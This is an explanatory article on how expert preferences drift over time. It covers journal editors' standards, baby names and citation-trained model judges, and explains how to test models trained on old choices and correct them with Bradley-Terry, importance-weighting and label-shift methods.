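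The participants in this experiment were not experts. Most came from a website for teenagers and young adults, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. Editors have more at stake, and referees usually write their reports before seeing anyone else's. Citing is closer to the experiment, because researchers can see how often others have cited a paper before deciding to cite it. The citation labels that Tong and colleagues used are therefore probably more exposed to social influence than journal tiers are. A model's output could also sway editors who consult it.

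### Fashion with nobody behind it

Tastes can change even without advertising, as they do for first names. The New York Times' *How Can the Marketplace Gauge Fashions?* (2002) describes how the sociologist Stanley Lieberson explained the rise and fall of names such as Madison, which was the 539th most popular name for American girls in the 1980s and the second most popular in 2001. In his book *A Matter of Taste* (2000), he argues that parents want a name that is different, but not too different. A few adventurous parents pick an odd name. Other parents get used to hearing it and choose it too, until it is so common that adventurous parents pick something else.

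Other research on names fits this account. Lieberson and Lynn, in *Popularity as Taste*, considered outside explanations such as migration to cities, ethnic diversity and the internet, and found them inadequate. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that outside events very rarely affected the popularity of names. Gureckis and Goldstone (2009), in *How you named your child*, found that parents favour names that are already on the rise. But research reported in Neuroscience News' *What’s in a Name?* found that being common counts against a name in the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* warns that looking only at names that boomed and crashed can easily exaggerate these effects.

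Editors reward originality, and the tenth paper to apply a new method is less original than the first, even if it is just as well done. An editor could therefore value originality just as much for twenty years and still reject, at the end, a paper she would have accepted at the start.

### New knowledge and new judges

New knowledge can have the same effect. Once someone has published a finding, a proposal to look for it is no longer original. If someone shows that a popular method gives false results, papers that use it stop looking rigorous. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information and changes in who is being asked among the causes of preference drift, but relies on earlier work for both. Its own experiments simulated drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, so they show how drift affects a trained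 model but not how often new knowledge causes it. This makes new knowledge the least well measured of the causes discussed here.

A group's taste can change through turnover even if none of its members change their minds. Suppose seven of a journal's ten editors put rigour first and three put novelty first. If four of the seven retire and their replacements put novelty first, seven of the ten editors will then favour novelty.

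First names again show how tastes can change when new people join a group. By 2001, José ranked 30th among American boys' names, and Luis, Carlos and Jesús were also in the top 70. The New York Times attributed this to Latino immigration. But newcomers adapt, which reduces the effect. Among Mexican-American mothers in Illinois in 1985–88, José ranked only fifth, behind Michael, Daniel, David and Anthony. A new editor may likewise adopt much of the taste of the board she joins.

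### The bar, the weights and the candidates

These causes don't all change the same thing, and a formula helps to keep the changes apart. Give item i a list of features xᵢ, such as its novelty and rigour. The criterion weights at time t, written w_t, are how much each feature counts in the judgement, and b_t is the quality bar. Then

P(item i accepted at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_t · xᵢ − b_t))

where w_t · xᵢ is the item's score, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. An item that scores exactly at the bar has a 50% chance.

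Suppose item A has novelty 3 and rigour 1, and item B has novelty 1 and rigour 3. With a weight of 1 on novelty and 2 on rigour, A scores 3 + 2 = 5 and B scores 1 + 6 = 7. The table shows what happens when the bar rises from 4 to 6, and when the two weights swap. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the editors prefer B to A when they compare the two directly.

| Weights (novelty, rigour) | Bar | Score of A | Score of B | A accepted | B accepted | B preferred to A |
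| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Raising the bar changes A from a likely acceptance to a likely rejection, but B is still better by the same margin. Swapping the weights makes A better than B.

The mix of candidates can change while the bar, the weights and the judgement of any given item stay the same. This is called covariate shift. With weights (1, 2) and a bar of 4, editors would accept about 91% of a pile with 80 items like B and 20 like A. If the proportions were reversed, they would accept about 78%. Someone watching only the acceptance rate could mistake this drop for a higher bar.

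In practice, a stronger pool of candidates often does raise the bar, because the number of places is limited. If every new candidate had one more point of rigour, every score would rise by 2, and a journal that wanted to accept the same share of candidates would have to move its bar from 4 to 6. The second row of the table would then apply to the original A if it were resubmitted unchanged.

A journal's own rules can also change what it receives. In a separate study of page limits, Card and DellaVigna found that authors submitting to the *American Economic Review* shortened their papers by about 5% on average after the journal imposed a limit. When the less prestigious *Journal of the European Economic Association* imposed one, it lost longer papers instead. Both journals had previously been more likely to invite revisions of longer papers, so the European journal's limit may have driven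 away the kind of paper its editors liked.

Clear evidence that weights have moved is harder to find. In the top five economics journals, the share of articles from each field stayed fairly constant from 1970 to 2012, but how often each field's articles were cited changed. Relative to the pattern before 1990, later theory papers received about 28% fewer citations and later papers in international economics about 67% more. This looks like a change in what economists value, but the later theory papers could also have been weaker, and we can't determine which from citation counts.

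### When the features themselves change

An item's features can change even if its text doesn't. If other people publish similar work, A's novelty might fall from 3 to 1. If the editors' weights stay at (1, 2) and their bar stays at 4, A's score drops from 5 to 3 and its chance of acceptance drops from 73% to 27%. A model that reads only A's text would still give it a novelty of 3.

The judgement may also start to depend on something missing from the model's input. Suppose editors start to care whether authors share their data, and give this a weight of 3. A's authors do and B's don't, so with the old weights of (1, 2), A now scores 8 against B's 7, and editors prefer it 73% of the time. A model given only novelty and rigour cannot learn the real reason. If rigorous papers are also the ones that share data, rigour will seem to have become more important. If every candidate shares data, every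 score rises by 3, which looks exactly like the bar falling by 3.

Paper length is a real example of information a model might not have. Gong's pitches are all about the same length, however long the original papers were. In the top economics journals, the longest fifth of papers received nearly seven times as many citations as the shortest fifth, after controlling for field, journal, age and number of authors. Length probably stands in for other things the pitches leave out, such as extra checks and analyses.

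### Why comparisons within a period cancel the bar

Suppose a journal decides on A and B separately in the same period, and accepts just one of them. Under the formula, the odds of accepting an item (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) are e^(w_t · xᵢ − b_t). The odds that the accepted item is B are B's odds divided by A's:

e^((w_t · x_B − b_t) − (w_t · x_A − b_t)) = e^(w_t · (x_B − x_A))

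The bar appears once with each sign and drops out. What remains is the Bradley-Terry model, with the weighted sums as scores.

The table confirms this. With the bar at 4, the chance of accepting B and rejecting A is 0.256, and the chance of accepting A and rejecting B is 0.035. With the bar at 6, the chances are 0.534 and 0.072. In both cases, when only one item is accepted, it is B 88% of the time.

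Now suppose the journal judged A at time t and B at a later time u. The difference in their margins over the bar is

(w_u · x_B − b_u) − (w_t · x_A − b_t) = (w_u · x_B − w_t · x_A) − (b_u − b_t)

and the last term, the rise in the bar, does not cancel. If the weights stayed at (1, 2) while the bar rose from 4 to 6, A cleared its bar by 5 − 4 = 1 and B cleared its bar by 7 − 6 = 1. Given that only one got in, the chance that it was B is now 50%, although B is the better item by the editors' own unchanged weights. A model trained on many such pairs would underrate recent work.

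The same thing can happen with tier labels. If a model learns from pitches published over ten years and the bar for the top tier rose in that time, some of the older "exceptional" pitches would only count as "strong" today. Pairing papers with similar dates, as Tong and colleagues did, largely avoids this. Son and colleagues take the same precaution in their version of the Bradley-Terry model, where scores can change over time but each comparison uses two scores from the same moment.

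Matching two items by date cancels the bar only if both faced the same one. Two papers from the same month may have gone to journals of very different standing, or one may have gone to a special issue that needed filling. Matching never cancels the weights, so comparisons from 2015 always reflect the weights of 2015.

### Sudden, gradual and cyclical change

Suppose a record of A-against-B choices covers ten years, and the weights move from (1, 2) to (2, 1) in that time. They might switch overnight halfway through, so that editors choose A 12% of the time for the first five years and 88% for the last five. They might move steadily, so that the chance that editors choose A rises from 12% through 50% to 88%. Or they might follow a ten-year cycle, reaching (2, 1) in the middle and returning to (1, 2) at the end. In all three cases, editors choose A half the time on average over the ten years,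 and a model trained without dates would learn that A and B are equally good.

But at the end of the record, editors prefer A 88% of the time after a switch or a steady trend, and only 12% of the time after a full cycle. We can use dates to tell the difference if the record is long enough, since half a cycle looks just like a trend.

Models of preference change differ in the kinds of change they allow. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) assumes that each user of a recommendation system belongs to one of several types and can switch suddenly to another, but only a limited number of times. Son and colleagues limit only how much the scores can change overall, which allows for both sudden and gradual change.

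Economics journals have seen both gradual and sudden change. Papers grew longer gradually, but between 1990 and 1992, articles in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* went from among the least cited in the top five journals to the most cited. Card and DellaVigna link this to a change in editorial policy, though they don't establish whether new editors were responsible. Field, length and number of authors explain only a small part of the differences in citations between the journals, so a model limited to those features would have missed most of the jump. Some of the jump may also reflect the journal's growing prestige.

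Cycles in taste are harder to find than talk of revivals suggests. In Language Log's *Names in the Frequency Domain*, the linguist Mark Liberman looked for them in 131 years of American first names. Among the 457 girls' names and 487 boys' names that appeared in every year, he found that slow changes dominated, with periods longer than the record. Language Hat's *Fashions in Given Names* quotes his conclusion that names seldom came into fashion, went out and came back. His method would have missed a name that disappeared completely before its revival, and 131 years is too short to show a cycle of two centuries. Even so, a few famous comebacks are weak evidence that an old standard will return on schedule. Most records of expert choices are far shorter, so they would be even less useful for predicting a return.

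## Testing whether the model is out of date

Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the record held out of training. This can't show whether the model is out of date, because the test decisions come from the same years as the training decisions. If a journal's editors changed their standards in 2021, a model trained and tested on decisions from 2010 to 2020 would get the same score as if they hadn't. A useful test needs later decisions and something to compare the score with, since a low score may only mean that the task is hard.

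### Testing forward in time

A time-forward test uses choices made after the training record ends. Tong and colleagues trained their citation judges on papers from 2024 or earlier, then tested them on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The papers in each pair covered the same narrow subject and came out in the same month. The citation counts date from 22 July 2026. The table compares the results with those from the main test, which used papers from the training years. "Before" and "after" refer to the citation training, and B stands for billions of parameters.

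| Base model | Training years, before | Training years, after | 2025 papers, before | 2025 papers, after | Change in the trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 80.9% | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 73.9% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 58.2% | 79.9% | 56.1% | 72.5% | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2% | 76.6% | 47.1% | 68.8% | −7.8 |
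| Qwen2.5, 3B | 28.0% | 72.8% | 25.1% | 65.9% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% | 23.3% | 66.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 58.7% | +0.8 |

Both Qwen3 judges did at least as well on 2025 papers as on older ones, but four of the five Qwen2.5 judges scored about 7 to 8 points lower on the 2025 papers, roughly twice the margin of error. All the judges learned from the same citation record, so its age can't by itself explain the difference between the two families.

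Mathematics, the judges' best subject on the main test, makes up a smaller share of the 2025 set, but adjusting for that changes the scores by less than a point. The two papers in a pair had to differ by at least 32 citations in computer science and physics, as in the main test, but by only 12 in mathematics and the remaining fields. Some of the drop in scores in the fields with the lower minimum may be due to harder pairs.

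Only computer science and physics remain for a fair comparison. The four Qwen2.5 judges whose scores fell lost 7 to 12 points in computer science and only 2 to 3 in physics, as we would expect if computer scientists' interests had changed faster than physicists'. Timing could also explain the difference. A 2025 paper had only about 7 to 19 months to collect citations before the count, so the test favors papers that were cited quickly, while a judge trained on older papers has mostly learned which ones were cited well over several years.

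Training still helped on 2025 papers, which Tong and colleagues take as a sign that the judges learned stable preferences, but it helped less than on older papers. The gain was 3 to 5 points smaller for the four Qwen2.5 models whose scores fell, and 1.6 and 3.0 points smaller for the two Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 scores held up only because the untrained versions did better on the 2025 set. Each of these differences has a margin of error of several points, and all the models were tested on the same pairs, so this is only a hint that the record had begun to go out of date.

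### What the base model had already read

Some of the text used to pretrain a language model is more recent than the expert choices it is later trained on. This can make an old record of choices look more current than it is.

Not all the companies disclose when their models' training data ends, so Tong and colleagues used release dates as an upper limit. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, so neither can have been trained on papers from 2025. The two Qwen3 models came out on 30 July and 6 August 2025 and might have been trained on many of them. Tong and colleagues compared pairs from January to July 2025 with pairs from September to December, which came out too late to be in Qwen3's training data. The larger trained judge scored 83.4% on the early pairs and 81.4% on the late ones, and the smaller scored 80.9% and 80.4%.

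So memorizing the test papers doesn't by itself explain why Qwen3 did well. But the late set has only 194 pairs, and the larger judge's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4. The check also doesn't rule out help from training data that shows which subjects were attracting attention. A model trained on text from the first half of 2025 has this information, which helps with papers from that autumn even if they weren't in its training data. One of the 2025 pairs sets a reinforcement-learning method for training language models against a way of generating practice instructions for them. Information about that year's interest in reinforcement learning would make the choice easier.

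This may be why performance in computer science dropped for Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen3, though Qwen3 is also a different and generally stronger family. Llama 3.1 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is the oldest of the three and its performance didn't drop. But its trained judge was the weakest on both tests, so its performance had less room to drop.

Researchers should note the age of the base model as well as the age of the expert choices. To measure how fast a record goes out of date, they should use a base model released before the test period begins. Even then, a publication date isn't a perfect safeguard, because a paper that a journal publishes in late 2025 may have circulated as a working paper for years, and the model may have been trained on it.

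### Training on old and recent records

A time-forward score doesn't show how much better a model trained on more recent data would do. To find out, researchers can train the same model twice, once on an old part of the record and once on an equally large recent part, and test both versions on the same new items.

Gong and colleagues ran this test in management. They trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 3,368 pitches from papers published in 2015–2020 and tested it on their usual 120 pitches, all from after June 2025. It put 46.7% in the right tier, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on the recent record. A pair of models working together scored 47.5% with the old record and 60.8% with the recent one. They conclude that the bar for quality shifts over time but the underlying signal lasts. They add that a model trained on decade-old decisions still beats both leading language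 models and today's editors.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. On a test of 120 pitches, 46.7% is 56 right answers and 58.3% is 70. The probability of getting a gap of 14 by chance depends on how many pitches exactly one model got right. If there were 40 such pitches, split 27 to 13, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. If there were 60, split 37 to 23, the figure is about 9%. The old record probably did worse, but the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

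The slices also differed in size. The recent model's 58.3% is the score of the main management model, which trained on 4,479 pitches, a third more than the old slice contained. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of training data size. If the management model's accuracy rose that way from 25% at 100 pitches to 58.3% at 4,479, each doubling added about 6 points, and training on 1,111 fewer pitches would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. The starting point of 100 pitches is a guess, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

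The labels may also be wrong for older papers, because Gong and colleagues gave each journal one fixed tier. If a journal rose from "strong" to "exceptional" after 2020, its 2015 papers count as exceptional in the old slice, even though its editors applied a lower standard then. A model trained on those labels would be too generous to new papers, regardless of whether the field's taste had changed.

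The old model clearly beat guessing. Its 5-point lead over the editors' majority vote is much less certain, because the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. Its lead over the best untrained model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 38.8%, is also within the margin of error. "Decade-old" describes only the oldest papers in the slice, since the newest were about five years old.

A stronger version of the experiment would draw 3,368 recent pitches at random, with the same number from each tier as in the old slice, and repeat the draw several times. It would also include models trained on the periods in between. A steady fall in accuracy as the record gets older would be much more convincing than one gap of 14 pitches.

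### Checking the bar and the order separately

Tier accuracy depends on both the bars and the ranking, so a drop in it doesn't show which is out of date. Researchers can detect a higher bar by comparing how often the model predicts each tier with how often that tier occurs, and changed weights by measuring pairwise accuracy.

Gong and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on the tier frequencies. The old model predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, or roughly 45 times when 30 would have been correct. They attribute this to growing competition for space in the top journals.

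A bar that is too low by this much would cost surprisingly little accuracy. We can check with the rough model used earlier, where d is the distance between neighbouring tiers in standard deviations of the noise. If all the bars are too low by δ, then

tier accuracy = 0.75 × [Φ(d/2 + δ) + Φ(d/2 − δ)] − 0.5

The recent model's accuracy of 58.3% implies a d of about 1.18. Suppose the old model ranks pitches equally well, but its bars are so low that it calls 45 of the 120 pitches exceptional. That requires a δ of about 0.58, and accuracy is 53.7%. If only the top bar is too low, accuracy is 56.8%. The loss is small because a lower bar also corrects some mistakes, such as exceptional pitches that the model would otherwise call strong.

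On these assumptions, the bar explains 1.5 to 4.6 of the 11.7 points lost. The smaller slice might explain another 2.5, which leaves about 5 to 8 points for worse ranking or chance. The excess of top labels doesn't show that the signal lasts, though Gong and colleagues may be right that it does.

Pairwise accuracy would give a better answer. The researchers ran their comparison test on a GPT-4.1 trained on the recent record, and running it on the old model would take little extra work. On the assumptions above, pairwise accuracy would stay near 88% if only the bar had moved, and would drop to about 80% if worse ranking explained all the rest. Researchers don't need a separate test, though, because they can turn the four tier probabilities into one score. They can count "exceptional" as 4, "strong" as 3, "fair" as 2 and "limited" as 1, and take the average weighted by probability. The 120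 pitches contain 5,400 pairs from different tiers, and the score ranks the two pitches in each pair.

A model may also assign too many top labels for reasons other than a higher bar. The old slice may have contained a larger share of top-tier papers than the recent one. Such a change is called label shift if the items within each outcome class stay alike. A model trained on a record with many exceptional papers gives borderline pitches that label. Researchers may also have learned to present ordinary studies in the way that only top journals' papers once did. An old model would then label more pitches exceptional even if editors had not become stricter.

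Even a good pairwise score wouldn't prove that taste had lasted, because Gong's models may rely partly on topic. Some journals specialise, and a journal of organisational psychology will probably still publish organisational psychology in ten years. A model that had only learned which subjects go with which journals would therefore lose accuracy very slowly. Testing old and recent models on pairs matched by topic, as Tong and colleagues did for their main judges, would control for this.

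### Finding which criterion has moved

A fall in pairwise accuracy shows that the order has changed, but not which criterion gained or lost weight. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that shows these weights. It predicts which of two comments a Reddit community will upvote more, using 19 attributes. Nine describe style, such as formality, humour and sarcasm, and ten are basic values, such as security and tradition.

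They had a large language model rewrite comments to show more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning and the other attributes the same. For each attribute, they trained a small model on the resulting pairs. They then trained the main model to weight the attributes for each community. Across 45 communities, it learned, for example, that members of a history forum value long answers and that members of a forum for stories of malicious compliance value sarcasm.

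Li and colleagues also tested the model on comments from later periods and report that it held up better than the simpler models they compared it with. This supports building a model around named criteria. However, the result is only relative, and the model could still become out of date, even if it does so more slowly than the others. Reddit votes are also a noisier record than editors' decisions because they depend on how many people see a comment.

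Because the model's weights are visible, another test is to fit the same kind of model to each period separately and compare the weights. If rigour gets a weight of 1 in 2015 and 2 in 2025, that would explain a fall in pairwise accuracy. The comparison could still mislead if the model omits a criterion, because that criterion's influence would show up in the weights of the criteria it tends to accompany.

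### How often experts contradict themselves

No model can predict an expert's choices better than the expert's consistency allows. Researchers can find that limit by showing people the same case more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, where they asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of children and past violent crimes.

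Each session had 60 choices, and the sessions were up to three days apart. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients swapping sides at random to stop people recognising the cases. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions and passed all the attention checks.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

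The best any model could do is predict each person's usual answer every time, so its accuracy on these cases would top out at between 80% and 94%. Most studies can afford to show a case only twice, which calls for a small correction. If a person gives their usual answer with probability q, two answers differ with probability r = 2q(1 − q). Turning this round gives

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

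If experts reverse themselves on 32% of repeated pairs, the limit is 80%, not 68%. When some pairs are harder than others, the true limit is slightly lower than the formula gives.

A model can score lower on new pairs without being out of date, because the limit on accuracy can differ between periods. Suppose a model scores 76% on old pairs and 70% on new ones, but the new pairs are closer calls, with a limit of 80% compared with 88% for the old pairs. Since guessing scores 50%, the model achieves 26 of a possible 38 points above guessing on the old pairs and 20 of a possible 30 on the new ones, or about two-thirds both times.

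Ratings have a similar limit. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model interviewed them about their tastes, and a prediction system learned from the interviews and 255 of each person's ratings. Its predictions for the other 45 photographs were off by 0.549 points on average. When the participants rated photographs again later, their new ratings differed from the old ones by more than that. Other participants, predicting from the same ratings and interview notes, made the largest errors.

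As with Goldberg's clinicians, the model gains by leaving out people's inconsistency, while a second rating adds more of it. If the noise in each rating is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a model that captured someone's taste perfectly would miss their rating by 0.80σ on average, while their own second rating would miss it by 1.13σ. A model's error about the taste itself could be almost as large as the noise, and the model would still predict the rating better than the person's second attempt. So beating people's own consistency is a lower standard than it sounds, and a model that meets it may still have room to improve. The second ratings may also differ because people's tastes changed between ratings.

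### Telling noise from change

If an expert gives two different answers to the same question, she may have changed her mind or she may have been undecided. A model should ignore reversals that come from indecision, but whether it should follow a change of mind depends on why she changed it. Keswani and colleagues separated the two cases by measuring two kinds of stability.

The first measure is how consistently someone answers the repeated cases. The second is how often simple models, fitted separately to that person's choices in each session, agree on 10,000 random cases, corrected for chance agreement. Someone whose answers to repeated cases vary but whose model stays the same has a steady policy and applies it inconsistently. If the model also changes, the policy may have changed too.

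They split the participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| | Model stable | Model unstable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers unstable | 55 people | 153 people |

Most people were stable on both measures or unstable on both, and this limits what the method can show. Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so someone who answers carelessly will seem to have a new policy in every session. Many of the 153 people who were unstable on both measures may just have given noisy answers. Splitting at the median also labels half of the participants unstable on each measure, however steady they all are.

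Changes over time give better evidence. Agreement between the models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), whereas pure noise would make two sessions disagree equally whether they were one day apart or ten. Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on one session and measured its errors on the later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, errors grew significantly over time when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and the growth fell just short of significance when it was trained on session 2. For everyone else, the growth was smaller.

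Growing errors suggest that these people were changing, but their values may not have been what changed. A model trained on their early answers would also do worse over time if they got bored and answered more carelessly. Each case appeared twice per session, so boredom can be tested by counting how often people contradict themselves within a session. If they do so just as often in late sessions as in early ones, boredom isn't the reason for the growing errors.

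A journal could make the same comparison by asking its editors to judge 50 pairs twice in one week and again three years later. If they reverse 15% of their choices within the week, that is the noise rate. A 15% reversal rate over the three years would then mean their preferences had been stable, while at 25% the extra 10 points would be change. The kidney study's design is worth copying, but its figures are weak evidence of how fast professional standards move, because it lasted about two weeks and asked laypeople about imaginary patients.

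### Tests that don't measure taste

Any of these tests can fail if a model can get the right answer more easily than by judging the items. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their pilot, described in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*. In their test, TasteBench, a model sees two posters, brand designs, book covers or pieces of technical design and picks the one that is better made. Three human experts supplied the right answers for 250 pairs.

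The better item was nearly always in the first position, so a program that always answered "A" would score 95.6%, and one that looked only for a telltale word in the file names would score 91.2%. Randomising the positions fixed the first problem, and removing such words from the file names would fix the second. But many pairs were also too easy. Even after randomisation, all five models tested got every brand, book and technical pair right. They differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored about 84% to 91%.

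On a test like this, a model trained on choices from 2015 and one trained on choices from 2025 would get the same excellent score, so taste would appear not to have changed in ten years. Tong and colleagues avoided the position problem by balancing the answers and showing every pair in both orders. Easy pairs are harder to avoid, because researchers drop close calls to get reliable labels. A change in how experts weigh the criteria shows up mainly in pairs where the criteria conflict, so a test made up of one-sided pairs would miss it.

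A test for ageing should include plenty of conflicting pairs, with several experts judging each one to keep the labels reliable. Researchers should also score trivial rules on it, such as always choosing the first item or the longer text. If a trivial rule scores nearly as well as the trained model, the test can't show whether the model is out of date.

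## Correcting the model without new expert decisions

A journal may find out that its model is out of date long before it has enough new decisions to retrain it. Reviews take months, and an outside developer may never see the rejections. But new submissions keep arriving, and the journal may publish its acceptance rate. How well this information can correct the model depends on whether the mix of submissions, the quality bar or the criterion weights have changed.

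### When the mix of submissions changes

Under covariate shift, editors would judge any given paper as before, but they receive different papers. A model trained on the old record fits best the kinds of paper that were common then. Write p(x) for the old frequency of an item x, q(x) for its new frequency, and L(x) for the model's loss on it. The average loss on the new submissions is

Σ q(x) × L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x)

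The right-hand side is an average over the old record, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight q(x)/p(x). This weighting lets us train for the new submissions using only old decisions.

If a topic grows from 10% to 40% of submissions, each old example on that topic gets a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, and every other example gets 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67. In a record of 1,000 decisions, the 100 on the growing topic count as 400 and the other 900 count as 600.

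Abstracts are harder, because almost every one is unique and has no frequency to count. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that estimating the old and new frequencies separately and then dividing them tends to work poorly. It's easier to train a classifier to tell old submissions from new ones, which needs no expert because the dates supply the labels. Give it equal numbers of each, and let c(x) be the probability it assigns to x being new. Among papers like x, the share of new ones is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so if the classifier is accurate,

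q(x) / p(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new submissions, the growing topic has 100 old papers and 400 new ones. The classifier should give each paper in that topic an 80% chance of being new, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The other topics have 900 old papers and 600 new ones, so each of their papers should get a 40% chance, and the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67.

The classifier can also distinguish new papers from old ones too well. If most new papers mention software that didn't exist five years ago, it will identify them by those mentions and give nearly every old paper a weight close to zero. Developers should remove such clues if editors wouldn't care about them. If the new papers are on a subject that the old record doesn't cover at all, weighting can't help, because there are no old decisions on that subject to weight.

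Unequal weights also make the result noisier. A common way to estimate how many equally weighted decisions a weighted record is equivalent to is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares. In the example, this gives 1,000²/(100 × 16 + 900 × 0.44), or 500 decisions, half the original number.

Importance weights are not always worth the noise they add. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who proposed them, showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that with enough data they are the best choice when the model is too simple to match the real judgement, but that equal weights are best when the model can match it. Suppose editors give rigour a weight of 2 in the growing topic and 1 everywhere else, but the model has only one weight for rigour. It has to compromise, at roughly 1.1 for the old mix of topics, and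 importance weighting moves this to roughly 1.4, which suits the new mix. A model that can learn a separate rigour weight for each topic doesn't have to compromise, so importance weights only add noise.

### Importance weights in large networks

Large neural networks can fit almost any training record perfectly, so importance weights may not affect them at all. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. The weighting changed how many images the networks called dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with very different importance weights agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random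 starting point.

The likely reason is that once a network gets every training example right, there are no mistakes left to trade off. Further training moves the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The boundary's final position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a similar theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

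When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, the networks could still fit the wrong labels, and the importance weights still had little effect. Records of expert choices are at least as noisy, so a large network trained on them for long enough would probably also fit the noise and leave the weights with little effect.

A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but the amount depended on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to how the submissions changed. Leaving out examples worked better than giving them less weight. In the topic example, a developer could keep all 100 papers on the growing topic and a random 150 of the others. This gives the right 40% share but discards 750 expert decisions.

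These results matter less for the short fine-tuning that developers usually give language models. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. The effect of the weights faded there too, but with the most extreme weights it took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, and Gong and colleagues trained their GPT-4.1-nano models for three. Importance weights would probably still affect a model trained this briefly, but by an amount that depends on when training stops. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training is limited, the benefit depends partly on how the weights affect the distance between the examples and the boundary.

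### Reward models that meet new kinds of text

Covariate shift is also a problem in training chatbots. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of a chatbot's early responses, then scores its later responses during further training. As the chatbot changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared. The reward model's scores keep rising even after people stop finding the responses any better.

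In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) corrected for this without collecting new comparisons. They calculated the importance weights directly instead of estimating them with a classifier, because a language model gives the exact probability of any response. The weight of an old pair is the probability that the current model would write both responses, divided by the probability that the original model would. Partway through training the language model, they retrained the reward model with these weights, then continued training.

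On a summarising task, the judge preferred the summaries of a model with 1 billion parameters to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard training. The weights probably explain only part of this difference, because they were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. They did this because their upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, which makes very unequal weights risky.

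Standard training penalises the language model for moving away from its original version. The full method also changes this penalty, measuring it from a more recent version instead. In a separate comparison with one run of each method, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing the penalty but keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%, which achieved about two-thirds of the full method's gain.

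*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the chatbot's latest responses, and reports faster training and better results. Both experiments deal with new responses, not new preferences. In Ackermann's main tests, the judge was a larger, fixed reward model, so the preferences couldn't change.

### When the acceptance rate changes

Suppose an old model accurately predicted the chance of acceptance for 100 submissions: 0.80 for each of 10 strong papers, 0.40 for each of 20 middling ones, and 4/70, or about 0.06, for each of 70 weak ones. The expected number of acceptances was therefore 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. The acceptance rate has since fallen to 12%, and we want to correct the model's predictions without seeing which papers the editors accepted.

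One possibility is label shift, in which fewer papers are acceptable but the accepted papers look the same as before, and so do the rejected ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that editors accept item x are

P(accepted | x) / P(rejected | x) = [P(x | accepted) / P(x | rejected)] × [P(accepted) / P(rejected)]

Label shift leaves the first factor on the right unchanged and changes only the second. Taking logarithms,

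new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(0.12/0.88) − ln(0.20/0.80) = old log-odds − 0.61

The strong papers fall from 0.80 to 0.69, the middling ones from 0.40 to 0.27 and the weak ones from 0.06 to 0.03.

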